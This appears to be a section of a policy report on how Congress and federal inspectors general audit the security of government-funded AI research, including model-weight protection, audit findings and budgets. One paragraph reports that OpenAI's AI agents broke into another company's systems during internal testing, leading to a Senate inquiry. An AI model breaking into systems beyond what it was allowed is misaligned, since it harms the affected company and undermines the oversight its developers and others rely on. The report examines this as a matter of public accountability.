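### The committees with a claim on AI security

Congress divides this subject among committees, much as the executive branch divides it among agencies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, publishes a guide to these committees. The table uses the May 2026 version and adds the House oversight committee and the two appropriations committees.

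| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy and its laboratories | Energy and Natural Resources | Science, Space, and Technology; Energy and Commerce |
| NSF and civilian science policy | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Military research and nuclear weapons | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Intelligence agencies | Intelligence | Intelligence |
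| How the government runs as a whole | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Oversight and Government Reform |
| Annual funding | Appropriations | Appropriations |

The Genesis Mission relates to every row of the table. A senator concerned about its security could raise the matter in several committees, but each committee could assume that another was dealing with it. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposes a joint committee of both chambers, though it focuses mainly on AI that automates AI research.

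Several committees have already acted on their claims to jurisdiction. A House Oversight subcommittee held a general hearing on AI in September 2025 (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). In June 2026 the House Science Committee took up a bill to give CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, a legal basis. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said the centre's funding should perhaps be higher than even the proposed amendments would allow (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*).

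Congress can also question companies about research that no inspector general may audit. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, opened an investigation of OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during internal testing in July. Hawley sent 16 questions, due October 1, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). His subcommittee also held a hearing on September 30, where researchers and legal scholars discussed how to protect government systems from such agents, according to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

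A letter like this works only if the company cooperates or the committee follows it with a subpoena. Mother Jones doubted that OpenAI would comply, because the company had given House members only some of the incident logs they requested, and a week late. The chair of the full Senate committee can issue subpoenas without the minority's consent.

### How Congress steers inspectors general

Congress has the most control over an inspector general when it passes a law, as it did to require the annual cybersecurity evaluation. A similar law requiring reviews of AI research would guarantee the subject some attention, but without more staff the office would have to drop other work.

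Committees can also give instructions in the reports that accompany bills. GAO's review of Responsible AI began with a provision in a 2024 Senate report on the annual defence bill. The review was published more than two years later, a long time for a subject that changes as fast as AI.

A letter is quicker and less binding. Senator Joni Ernst has sent such requests to the defence inspector general. In May 2026 she chaired the Armed Services subcommittee responsible for the Pentagon's research leadership and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research. The inspector general has good reason to take her requests seriously, because the Armed Services Committee writes the department's annual policy bill. But the inspector general decides how to respond. If a senator asked how DARPA protects the models it pays for, the inspector general could open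 an audit, add the question to one already under way, or explain that the office had more pressing work.

Appropriations work more slowly. Congress sets the office's budget and can provide money or instructions for a particular subject. Unless Congress specifies how extra money should be used, the inspector general can spend it on something other than AI. If Congress asks for AI work without adding money, that work has to compete with the office's existing duties.

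The elections of November 2026 will change who sends these requests. The new Congress meets in January 2027 and will fill its committee posts again. Neither Ernst nor Representative Don Bacon, who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee responsible for the Pentagon's AI programmes, ran for another term, so their subcommittees will need new chairs. If control of a chamber changes, its committee chairs pass to the other party, usually to each committee's senior minority member. On House Science that was Zoe Lofgren, who also helped lead a commission on AI that House Democrats set up for 2026, according to her office's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025).

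Bills that have not become law by January lapse, and their supporters must reintroduce them. Audits that an inspector general has begun can continue, because they do not depend on the senator who asked for them.

### One project, several auditors

In a hypothetical example of how these layers fit together, a company lends its frontier model to a national laboratory run for the Department of Energy. The laboratory installs a copy on its supercomputer and trains it further to design heat-resistant materials. A university team with an NSF grant supplies experimental data and logs in remotely to test the results. The Department of Defense pays the laboratory to adapt the model for missile parts.

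The Energy Department's inspector general may audit the laboratory's work, including who can access the model weights, how the laboratory vets users and what the department required of the contractor. The defence inspector general may examine what the Pentagon bought, which security terms it set and whether anyone enforced them. The NSF's inspector general may check the grant and the university's handling of the data. GAO could examine all three agencies in one review.

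Parts of this project have more than one auditor. Both the energy and defence inspectors general could ask to see the access logs for the missile work, because it runs on an energy laboratory's computer and is paid for with defence money. The energy department's internal reviewers might test the same machine. Two reviews could catch more errors than one, but the laboratory's security staff would have to answer similar questions twice, perhaps under different rules. If the missile work moved to a classified system, the energy inspector general's annual evaluation would no longer cover it.

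The university's connection to the laboratory is easier to miss, because the separate mandates of the NSF and energy inspectors general don't require either office to review it before something goes wrong. Suppose a thief steals a student's account and uses it to download the adapted weights. The NSF's inspector general could ask how the university protected the account, and the energy inspector general could ask why the laboratory let that account download the weights. The two offices may share their findings, and would have to in order to reconstruct the whole theft. The FBI would probably investigate the break-in, but only afterward.

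None of these audits cover the company's original copy of the model, which is in its private data centre. Even if the laboratory guarded its own copy perfectly, a thief could still steal the original weights from the company. The government could offer the company help under the June memorandum, and a committee of Congress could demand answers. The agreement between the company and the laboratory could also give federal auditors access to the company's security records, if the department asked for this before accepting the model.

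## What have inspectors general checked so far, and against which rules?

Inspectors general have tested how agencies secure their computers, check researchers' foreign ties, control exports and adopt AI. No known public audit has tested how well an agency protects the weights of an advanced AI model. The Department of Energy's inspector general has come closest, examining many of the defences a thief would have to get past to steal them.

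Every audit needs criteria, meaning the laws, rules or standards that auditors judge their findings against. Under the Yellow Book, a full finding has four parts: the criteria, the condition (what the auditors saw), its cause and its effect. For example, auditors who find a departed researcher's account still open after a month can report a violation if a rule required the laboratory to close it within a day. Without such a rule, they can only argue that the laboratory waited too long.

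### Federal information security law

The broadest of the rules is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which requires the annual evaluation of the Department of Energy's unclassified systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the detailed requirements. Its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, includes controls for user accounts, activity logs, encryption and the repair of known flaws. Inspectors general rate security programmes from level 1, where staff improvise, to level 5, where good practice is routine and keeps improving. The White House budget office treats level 4 as effective.

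For fiscal year 2024, auditors tested controls at 29 Department of Energy locations, scanned machines for known flaws and checked whether managers had fixed earlier problems. KPMG scored six sites in more depth. According to the department's Office of Inspector General in *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), the department had carried out 19 of 63 earlier recommendations. The office made 79 new ones, and managers accepted 75. Three sites asked auditors not to retest old problems that year because the fixes were not finished.

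The total of 123 old and new recommendations was nearly double the previous year's. That does not prove that security got worse, because the total includes recommendations from the office's other cybersecurity reports and auditors who test more usually find more. The individual findings are better evidence. At one location, 58 of 62 workstations ran software that its makers no longer supported. At another, auditors found missing updates on 10 of 15 servers in 2023 and on 17 of 18 a year later.

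Several findings concern defences that would matter if someone tried to steal a model:

- None of the six sites had effective controls against data exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a network. Three of them scored only 1 or 2.
- None of the six reached level 4 in managing privileged accounts, which give administrators broad control of a system. Five did reach it in requiring those users to log in by a method that resists phishing.
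- One site had web servers and five shared folders that allowed anonymous access to directories of sensitive information.
- Another site's logs recorded too little to show whether anyone had authorised a change to the system.

Most of the six sites could therefore confirm an administrator's identity but did not adequately limit what that person could do. Staff at a site with such poor logs might never learn that someone had altered a model. The office withheld the sites' names, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them trains AI models.

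The evaluation also shows how slowly the laboratories adopt new rules. NIST published the fifth revision of its catalogue in September 2020 and agencies had a year to adopt it, but four of the six sites had not fully done so by 2024. Those four still ran 82 of their 101 systems under the old version, and at least 57 of the 82 held sensitive unclassified information. Officials blamed limited resources and other priorities. The laboratories could take just as long to apply a new rule on AI models to the computers that hold them.

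In the following year's review, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General issued 33 findings, 13 of them repeated from earlier years, and made 73 recommendations. Managers at two locations rejected nine of the recommendations, but the office kept those open because it considered its test results sound. It traced some weak access controls to managers who had not responded to changes in risk or had not noticed that people had access they did not need.

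The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) assigns 24 of the 73 recommendations to sites under the Office of Science and 22 to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). These two parts of the department oversee most of the national laboratories, so many of the open recommendations apply to places where researchers are likely to train scientific models. Two recommendations from a 2023 audit of unclassified cybersecurity at Los Alamos were also still open in March 2026.

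KPMG looked at a cause of such problems when it audited the Department of Energy's cybersecurity governance for the department's inspector general. The inspector general's public summary, *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), lists eight areas for improvement. Some contracts, policies or requirements were out of date and lacked standard terms for contractors and subcontractors. The department also had no complete inventory of its information systems. It accepted all 11 of the auditors' recommendations.

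Both problems would affect an audit of AI research. Auditors cannot select a computing cluster for testing if it is missing from the inventory, and a contractor can dispute a finding based on a rule that is not in its contract. The summary does not identify the contracts, because the office withheld the full report to protect sensitive information. The office also withheld all of *The Department of Energy’s Unclassified Cybersecurity Program for Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a letter to management. Outsiders may therefore underestimate how much the office has checked.

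### Rules on researchers' foreign ties

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), issued in January 2021, directs agencies to protect the research they fund from foreign government interference. Under it, researchers must disclose certain information, agencies must set consequences for breaking the disclosure rules, and institutions that receive awards must run research security programmes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added requirements for risk assessments and training.

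In March 2023 the Department of Energy created an office to check for foreign influence among applicants for grants, loans and other awards. Its staff review a funding programme before the department announces it, then the applications, and then the funded projects. They advise the department's programme offices, which decide who receives the money.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy's Pilot Vetting Process* (2026) concluded that this office had enough resources and authority. The staff who carried out the reviews, including contractors, had grown from 3 in May 2023 to 17 in August 2025, and the department had formally given the office its authority in January 2025.

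The auditors did find gaps in the office's procedures. It had worked for two years without a final handbook. It met every week with the department's counterintelligence staff but had no written agreement with them. It also had no formal training requirements for all its staff. One programme office had not yet moved its reviews into the shared electronic system.

Management accepted both of the auditors' recommendations. It required 14 hours of training for new employees and 8 for existing ones, and promised to prioritize the agreement with counterintelligence in fiscal year 2026. It also said it lacked the money to finish moving the reviews into the electronic system.

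This is the most favourable of the Energy Department audits, but its scope was narrow. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and identified the office's procedures. They did not report redoing a sample of the office's reviews to check whether staff had missed a risky applicant. They finished in August 2025, almost a year before the department announced its first Genesis projects, so a staff that was large enough then may be too small now.

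The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's list of the department's main problems, *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025), is less reassuring. Five weeks before the vetting audit was published, the office warned in it that the department "must provide sufficient resources to its vetting center" and that much of NSPM-33 remained unfinished. The department still needed standard disclosures and certifications for all funding applicants, which would help the office prosecute people who lie on them.

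That document ranks theft of intellectual property among the department's main national security challenges. More than 90 per cent of the department's funding goes to contractors, who must protect the research while working with laboratories and universities. The office considers research security harder in such a decentralised system, and harder still because of overlapping systems for managing grants, inconsistent award terms and weak oversight.

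The department has a stricter rule for its own employees and those of its laboratories. Order 486.1A, from 2020, bars them from joining foreign governments' talent recruitment programmes and restricts other activities sponsored by or linked to the government of what the department calls a "foreign country of risk". Employees must disclose such activities, and laboratories must report the disclosures every quarter.

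The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General collected all 89 disclosures that 16 of the 17 national laboratories had reported for fiscal years 2021 and 2022, and found that 49 lacked required information (*The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A*, 2025). Laboratories had failed to submit a quarterly report nine times. A departmental body was supposed to review the reports and requests for exemptions, but had never done so.

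The order also had gaps. Federal employees had to disclose a possible foreign activity before discussing it with the foreign organisation, but laboratory employees did not. The order set no consequences for violations and did not require staff to certify each year that they had complied. One laboratory employee had falsely denied foreign activities from 2019 to 2021, and the inspectors thought that a signed annual form stating the consequences of violations would help in similar investigations.

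Management accepted all five recommendations but objected to the inspectors' warning that national security interests might be at risk, calling it too broad a conclusion from a review of reporting and administration. The objection has some merit, since the inspectors did not show that any technology had leaked and their data was about three years old when they published. But incomplete disclosures make it harder to discover whether a researcher has a conflict of interest.

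### Exports, equipment and secure rooms

Export controls limit which technology may go abroad and who may receive it. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover technical data as well as weapons, so they can apply to a scientific article, and probably to an AI model that contains controlled weapons data.

In February 2024 someone complained to the inspector general's hotline that NNSA laboratories were publishing controlled research. Inspectors examined the four publications at issue, three from Los Alamos and one from Lawrence Livermore. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation Regarding National Nuclear Security Administration Laboratories Not Following Export Control Regulations* (2025) did not substantiate the complaint. Livermore's reviewers had found nothing controlled in its article. The Los Alamos articles did contain controlled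 information, but the laboratory had used an exemption that allows publication once a Department of Defense review office approves it.

NNSA officials doubted this was the right office to ask, because it reviews articles for national security concerns and has no authority to interpret the State Department's rules. They had advised the laboratories to ask the State Department instead, but said they could not order them to. The inspectors recommended asking the State Department for an official opinion on the exemption and following any resulting guidance. Management agreed and promised to prepare the requests by the end of 2025.

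The inspection covered only four articles, while Los Alamos alone produced 12,263 journal articles in 2024 and sent 94 of them to the defence office for approval. It responded to one complaint and was not designed to measure how often laboratories publish something they should not. It does show that laboratories and officials can disagree about who may approve a release. That dispute could recur if a laboratory wanted to publish the weights of a model trained on weapons data.

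Inspectors have also checked whether laboratories keep track of sensitive equipment. In September 2023, they reported that staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory had not marked 11,198 of 17,264 items as sensitive, though federal rules require this. Staff had also failed to classify $183 million of export-controlled property as high-risk, according to FedScoop's *National lab’s mismanagement of property put sensitive information and tech at risk*. The items included lasers and centrifugal separators. Two of the inspectors' recommendations were still open in March 2026. Model weights are harder to track than such equipment because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

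Secret AI work would need secure rooms and separate networks. After an anonymous complaint, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that secure rooms at the department's headquarters did not meet the intelligence agencies' security requirements. Its report, *Allegations of Management Concerns at the Department of Energy’s Office of Intelligence* (2025), warned that this could expose highly classified information and made two recommendations. The inspection covered headquarters, so it does not show whether secure rooms at the laboratories meet the requirements.

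### Audits of AI itself

The Department of Energy's inspector general has published one audit devoted to AI in the department's intelligence work. The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023 required intelligence agencies to adopt AI. It also set deadlines for policies, plans and training, and required the agencies' inspectors general to audit progress within two years. The energy auditors followed steps supplied by the inspector general for the Director of National Intelligence.

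*Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, examines 13 requirements. The auditors interviewed officials and reviewed documents between February and October 2024. The report credits the department's intelligence office with meeting one requirement, the appointment of a senior official for AI. An appendix marks a second as complete because the Director of National Intelligence had given the office new contracting powers, though the office had not yet used them. Most of the others depended on guidance that the Director had not issued.

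The intelligence office's chief information officer told auditors that the team had no experience of implementing AI and had concentrated on securing the network. The office had no AI-specific security policy and planned to rely on traditional controls, such as tracking and approving changes to its systems. Those controls are useful but do not address problems such as poisoned training data. Officials also said they lacked money and skilled staff and were running outdated computers.

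The auditors recommended that the office finish an overdue report to Congress, continue to seek funding, and train its officials in AI. Management agreed to all three. The audit measured how far the office had adopted AI but did not test whether anyone could steal a model. It also excluded AI that the national laboratories build for other intelligence agencies, which may include some of the laboratories' most sensitive models.

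An audit at the Department of Agriculture shows the same distinction more clearly. Its inspector general found that 73 of 82 uses of AI there lacked authorisation, which is a serious failure of control over the tools employees use. But this kind of failure can occur with or without poor security for the models an agency funds. An agency could authorise every chatbot on its computers and still leave the weights of a model it had paid to develop on an open server.

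Defence auditors have focused on governance and adoption too. On June 29, 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general announced a check on unfinished recommendations about AI policy and procedures. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) lists five earlier reports. One covers governance and purchasing at the central AI office, and two cover quantum technology. The other two, both classified, cover language technology at defence intelligence agencies and the use of the AI programme Maven at the agency that analyses satellite images.

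The announcement contains no findings. The evaluation should show whether managers kept their promises, which is useful because the department was slow to carry out its own Responsible AI plan. It will reveal little about theft unless the classified reports covered it or the evaluators widen their objective, as the announcement allows.

The energy inspector general's list of management challenges also treats AI mainly as a governance issue. It calls for common standards, better data management and a department-wide framework for developing and using AI. It describes the department's task as using AI for science and energy while "safeguarding systems that underpin them". It does not mention model weights or the Genesis Mission, though the office published it less than four weeks after the programme began.

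### No known audit of the Genesis Mission

No inspector general is publicly known to have completed or announced an audit of the Genesis Mission's security. The best evidence is the energy inspector general's semiannual report to Congress, which lists every audit and inspection report the office issued from October 2025 to March 2026, none of which has the Genesis Mission in its title.

Nine of the listed reports by the office's staff and contractors are about costs that government contractors claimed, and six are about financial statements. Cost audits can recover money, but they do not test who can copy a model. Only the audit of the vetting office has research security as its main subject, although several others cover cybersecurity. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Office of Audits Fiscal Year 2026 Work Plan* (2025), written two months before the programme began,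 lists more cost audits of the companies that run laboratories such as Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

The lack of an audit by March 2026 is not in itself a failure, because the programme was only four months old and the department did not announce its first research projects until July. The energy inspector general's audits and inspections of research security also take a long time. The review of the vetting office took 18 months and the one on foreign ties took 19. Auditors may have started work on the Genesis Mission since March, or may be doing it in secret. The office's report for April to September 2026 was due to reach Congress by the end of November.

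There also appears to be no public audit of how the NSF or the Department of Commerce protects AI models. Some of the energy inspector general's existing work indirectly covers parts of the Genesis Mission. For instance, if the annual cybersecurity evaluation includes a laboratory that hosts Genesis models, auditors may test the network that holds them. But they choose what to test under FISMA's general measures, which do not require them to look for models.

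### Which rule covers model weights?

Existing rules protect weights only as part of something else, such as a computer system or a funded project.

| Rule | What auditors can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FISMA and NIST's controls | Accounts, logs, encryption and updates on the system that holds the weights | How many copies may exist, and how capable an attacker the defences must stop |
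| NSPM-33 | Whether applicants disclosed foreign ties | How securely a laboratory stores the finished model |
| Order 486.1A | Whether staff reported activities linked to certain foreign governments | Theft by an outsider or by an employee with no such ties |
| Export controls | Whether a release or transfer needed approval | Security of models that these controls do not cover |
| Rules for classified work | Clearances, secure rooms and networks | Models that nobody has classified |

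FISMA comes closest, but the controls it requires depend on whether agency officials rate a system low, moderate or high, according to the harm that a breach would cause. Suppose a laboratory treats a new model as ordinary research data and gives the server that holds it a moderate rating. Auditors could find every required control in place even if the model would be valuable to a foreign weapons programme. They could question the rating only if they understood the model.

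The best-known attempt to write a standard for weights comes from RAND, a research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable state hacking organisations
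5. those organisations' highest-priority operations, with very large budgets and years to work.

The measures become stricter at each level and include keeping weights on a few controlled systems, limiting who can access the weights, and using hardware that protects them while the model is running. RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 at the time without help from national security agencies. These defences also slow researchers down, so requiring level 5 for every specialised scientific model would make little sense. An agency using the scale would have to decide which level each model needs.

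The audits above tested no rule that adopts RAND's levels, and no other federal requirement is known to adopt them. The Genesis Mission's executive order sets no specific protections for weights, and the June 2026 memorandum leaves its baseline practices to a later strategy. An agency could still require one of the levels in a laboratory's contract.

Without such a rule, an auditor can report a risk but hardly a violation. When the energy inspector general's auditors found 82 systems under the old NIST catalogue, they could cite a published standard and a deadline that had passed. Inspectors from the same office found that Order 486.1A set no consequences for false answers. They could not say that a laboratory had broken the order by failing to impose any, so they described the gap and asked the department to consider filling it.

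Suppose auditors find that 40 researchers at a laboratory have copied a model's weights to their own workstations. Every copy is encrypted, every account has a manager's approval, and the logs are complete. NIST's controls limit people to the access they need, so the auditors could ask whether all 40 needed a copy. The laboratory could reply that they did, and no rule limits how many researchers can have one.

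The auditors might cite RAND's advice as good practice, since the Yellow Book lets them use benchmarks as well as laws. But managers could fairly answer that nobody had told them to follow that advice. The auditors could recommend that the department set a limit, but they would have to persuade people who know the model better than they do that 40 copies are dangerous.

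## How much money and staff do inspectors general have?

The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General (OIG) received $90.0 million for fiscal year 2026 and planned for 272 full-time equivalents. The President asked Congress for $77.4 million for 2027, enough for 237 full-time equivalents. He also requested $1.2 billion in the same budget for a new office of AI and quantum computing. The figures below come from the OIG's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

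| | 2025 (enacted) | 2026 (enacted) | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $86.0 million | $90.0 million | $77.4 million |
| Staff (FTE) | 355 | 272 | 237 |
| Salaries and benefits | $62.8 million | $62.8 million | $52.0 million |
| Travel | $2.6 million | $2.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Training | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | $0.6 million |
| Information technology | $2.7 million | $4.6 million | $9.6 million |
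| Contract support for the information security audit | $805,000 | $814,000 | $814,000 |

Congress set the totals for 2025 and 2026 by law. The 2027 column shows a request, and the breakdown and staffing numbers in every column come from the office itself.

Staffing would fall by a third between 2025 and 2027, and most of that drop has already happened. In its report on April to September 2025, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General told Congress that it had lost about 30 per cent of its staff. Some retired, some lost their jobs, and others left through the Deferred Resignation Program, which gave federal employees several months' pay if they agreed to quit.

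The office's staffing fell by 23 per cent from 2025 to 2026, but the amount for salaries and benefits stayed the same to the nearest thousand dollars. That would mean the average cost of a full-time equivalent rose from about $177,000 to $231,000 in one year, which the office does not explain. The amounts for travel and training are also identical in both years, although the office told Congress it had cut spending on both, so the 2026 column may just repeat the plan for 2025. At the 2025 average, 272 full-time equivalents would cost about $48 million, almost $15 million less than the amount listed for salaries and benefits. If some of that money was left over, the office lacked staff more than it lacked money in 2026.

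### What the smaller budget would pay for

The request would cut travel funding by 54 per cent, although the office oversees 25 facilities across the country. Annual travel funding per full-time equivalent would fall from $9,600 to about $5,100. Auditors can read policies and many logs from Washington, but they may have to visit a laboratory to test an isolated computer or see who can enter a server room.

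Training spending would fall by 63 per cent, to about $2,600 per full-time equivalent. The inspector general certified, as the law requires, that this amount would meet all the office's training requirements for the year. The certification is weak evidence that the office is ready to audit AI research, because an auditor could presumably meet those requirements without learning how attackers steal or poison a model.

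The only large increase is for information technology, from $4.6 million to $9.6 million. Part of this is an accounting change, because the office is moving its technology spending into one division and a separate line for infrastructure drops from $2.4 million to $50,000. Together, the two lines rise by about $2.7 million. The money would support cloud computing, data analysis, and the hardware and software that investigators use to examine seized computers. These tools could help auditors find suspicious payments or search large sets of access logs.

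The $814,000 for the information security audit pays for outside help with the annual evaluation of unclassified systems. It is about 1 per cent of the office's budget. Spread evenly over the 29 locations that auditors tested for fiscal year 2024, it would come to about $28,000 each. The full cost of the evaluation is higher because the office's own employees also work on it, but the justification does not include that figure.

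The office also does not say how many of its staff know computer security. Its list of specialists includes accountants, fraud examiners, cybersecurity and data specialists, and investigators of computer crime, but not AI specialists. It does not give a number for any of these groups.

The office's priorities for 2027 include the department's "new and expanding artificial intelligence program" and research that affects national security, but its budget request has no separate amount for AI. The same staff would also oversee federal loans, nuclear weapons work, large construction projects and a $538.6 billion liability for cleaning up polluted sites. They would continue auditing the costs of laboratory and plant contracts worth $32.3 billion.

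### Efficiency or lost capacity?

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General attributes the smaller request to "efficiencies within the operations of the OIG" and expects to keep overseeing the department's high-risk areas. Some evidence supports this. In 2025 the office reorganised into four divisions, for audits, investigations, legal advice and management, and ended contracts that it considered unnecessary or duplicative. It reported a one-time saving of more than $20 million and said the quality of its work had not suffered. It published 36 audit and inspection reports in fiscal year 2025, 18 of them in the second half, so its output held steady while staff were leaving.

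But losing staff takes a while to reduce the number of reports. The office's recent reviews of research security took about a year and a half, so people who have since left probably did much of the work behind the 2025 reports. Counting reports also gives a short inspection of one complaint the same weight as an audit of 29 sites.

A one-time saving cannot pay salaries every year either. To show that 237 people could do the work of 272, the office would have to estimate how many hours the reorganisation and new software save. The justification includes no such estimate, and no objection from the inspector general that the President's amount is too low.

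### What Congress has decided for 2027

| Step | Amount for the Energy Department's OIG | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | $90.0 million | Law |
| Stopgap until December 11, 2026 | Roughly the 2026 rate | Law |
| President's 2027 budget | $77.4 million | Request |
| House bill | $80.0 million | Approved in committee |
| Senate draft | Missing | Draft |

The House figure comes from the bill as published by Congress. The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 34 votes to 25 on May 20 (*Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill would restore $2.6 million of the $12.6 million that the President proposed to cut, leaving the office with 11 per cent less than in 2026. The same bill would increase spending that supports AI (Picon, *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill*, 2026).

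The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its draft on November 12. The draft would give the whole department $54.2 billion, about $5 billion more than in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*.

E&E News reported in *Congress tosses IGs a life preserver* that Congress kept funding roughly level in its 2026 spending package for the inspectors general of the Department of Energy, the Department of the Interior and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The inspectors general had feared severe cuts after a year of dismissals and departures.

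Lawmakers also want the office to do more work. In a letter of November 20, 2026, which the Senate Appropriations Committee published, they asked it to evaluate Project Velocity, an initiative under which the Department of Energy revised 46 directives for its laboratories and other sites in August and cancelled four more. They want to know whether contractors influenced the changes and whether the department can still supervise them properly. They requested a briefing within 30 days on the scope and timing of the review. Their questions are mainly about safety, costs and contractors, but a review would probably occupy some of the auditors who could otherwise examine AI research.

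### The shortfall the office reported in 2023

Well before the departures of 2025, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General said it had too little money. In November 2023 Teri Donaldson, then its inspector general, wrote to the Secretary of Energy that it needed $165.2 million to correct a "historic shortfall" in its base budget. The money was for existing work, including research security, counterintelligence and nuclear weapons. The office wanted another $264.7 million to oversee programmes under three recent laws on infrastructure, energy and Puerto Rico's electricity supply.

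Donaldson's memorandum came with a report on the department's main problems. In it, the office said a lack of resources had limited its reviews of national security systems, high-value assets and the computers that control physical equipment. The most sensitive AI models would probably be on national security systems or count as high-value assets. The statement is therefore the most direct evidence that a lack of money has limited the kind of audit that frontier AI research needs.

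The statement also came from an office that was asking for money and had an interest in describing the shortage as severe. GAO has studied how the office estimates its costs. Even so, the 2026 appropriation is only a little over half of $165.2 million, and the 2027 request is a little under half, without adjusting for inflation. The justification for 2027 contains neither the earlier figure nor an explanation of why the office now needs so much less.

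Donaldson had made the same case to the House Science Committee in April 2023. She called her office "dramatically underresourced" and said it had received nothing extra to oversee the department's spending under the CHIPS and Science Act, according to Federal News Network. The infrastructure law let most of the department's programmes spend up to 3 per cent of their money on oversight, but she said most of this went on administration to help programmes pay out their money, and little on checking where it ended up.

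Jay Obernolte, who chaired the committee's oversight subcommittee, said he had not known about the problem. He suggested that Congress might need a new measure of whether an inspector general has enough money, based on how much activity the office must oversee. He also thought Congress should fund inspectors general when it funds new grants.

### The other agencies' offices

Inspectors general across the government lost staff in 2025. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to the Secretary of Homeland Security that the offices had lost "hundreds of key personnel", citing information from the offices. The Treasury's office expected to have 31 per cent fewer people than in 2024. The Department of Education's office had lost 20 per cent of its staff since the start of fiscal year 2024 and had its fewest auditors in decades. The health department's office expected to have almost 16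 per cent fewer people than in 2020.

The letter is partisan, accusing the administration of crippling inspectors general, and it gives no exact total. The percentages are more credible because they come from the offices themselves, but they start from different years and cannot be added up. The letter has no comparable figures for defence, the NSF or Commerce. It reports that hiring freezes covered inspectors general's offices, which could explain why the Energy Department's office may have left salary money unspent.

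The next table compares the offices that matter most for AI research. A cell marked "missing" means the comparison lacks that information, not that the office is poorly funded.

| Office | OIG budget | OIG staff (FTE) | Agency's budget | OIG share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, 2026 (enacted) | $90.0 million | 272 | $49.1 billion | 0.18% |
| Energy, 2027 (requested) | $77.4 million | 237 | $59.3 billion | 0.13% |
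| Defense | Missing | Missing | $1.072 trillion (2027 Senate draft) | Missing |
| National Science Foundation | Missing | Missing | $8.8 billion (2026) | Missing |
| Commerce | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Intelligence Community | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The Energy Department's totals come from the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), and the defence total comes from The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The table has too many gaps to show whether the Energy Department's office is better or worse off than the others.

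At the 2023 hearing, before the losses of 2025, Donaldson ranked her office third from the bottom among the large civilian agencies, ahead of only Education and the Social Security Administration. The ranking presumably compares each office's budget with its agency's, because it puts the much smaller NSF above Energy. The inspectors general of the NSF and NASA also testified and did not mention shortages, while the EPA's described a decade of flat or falling budgets.

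The defence inspector general may soon have far more AI spending to oversee. The administration has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure at the Department of Defense, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is almost as much as the Department of Energy's 2026 budget. The request is part of a separate $350 billion package that Congress would have to pass, so the department may never get the money.

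### Do inspectors general pay for themselves?

Supporters of inspectors general often argue that the offices bring in more than they cost. House Oversight Committee Democrats cite a CIGIE figure of $18 returned for every dollar spent in fiscal year 2024. If that figure is right, cutting these offices to save money makes little sense.

Offices vary widely around the average. From April to September 2025, the Energy Department's office reported a monetary impact of $17.6 million. Half of its budget for that year was $43 million, so the reported impact was about 41 cents per budget dollar. A single large settlement could change the result for such a short period. Managers also had yet to decide on another $173 million of costs that auditors had questioned.

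These totals include money that nobody has recovered. More than half of the $17.6 million consisted of costs that auditors had questioned or found unsupported. The agency decides whether a contractor must repay such costs. In the same six months, the department's managers ruled on $49.8 million of questioned costs and let the contractors keep all of it.

A more basic problem for research security is that nobody can count thefts that did not happen. The office's report describes a contract worker who lost a job with a subcontractor and emailed export-controlled technical data to a personal account. The department marked the person "Do Not Hire", and the investigation continued. The case resembles the theft of model weights much more than a padded invoice does, but the office's account puts no dollar value on it.

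Suppose a $1 million audit persuades a laboratory to fix a weakness, lowering the chance that someone steals a model from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. The audit is worth its cost if the theft would do at least $50 million of damage. Nobody has measured the change in risk or the damage, so the office's statistics would show $1 million spent and no savings. An inspector general who wanted to report a high return would choose cost audits and fraud cases instead.

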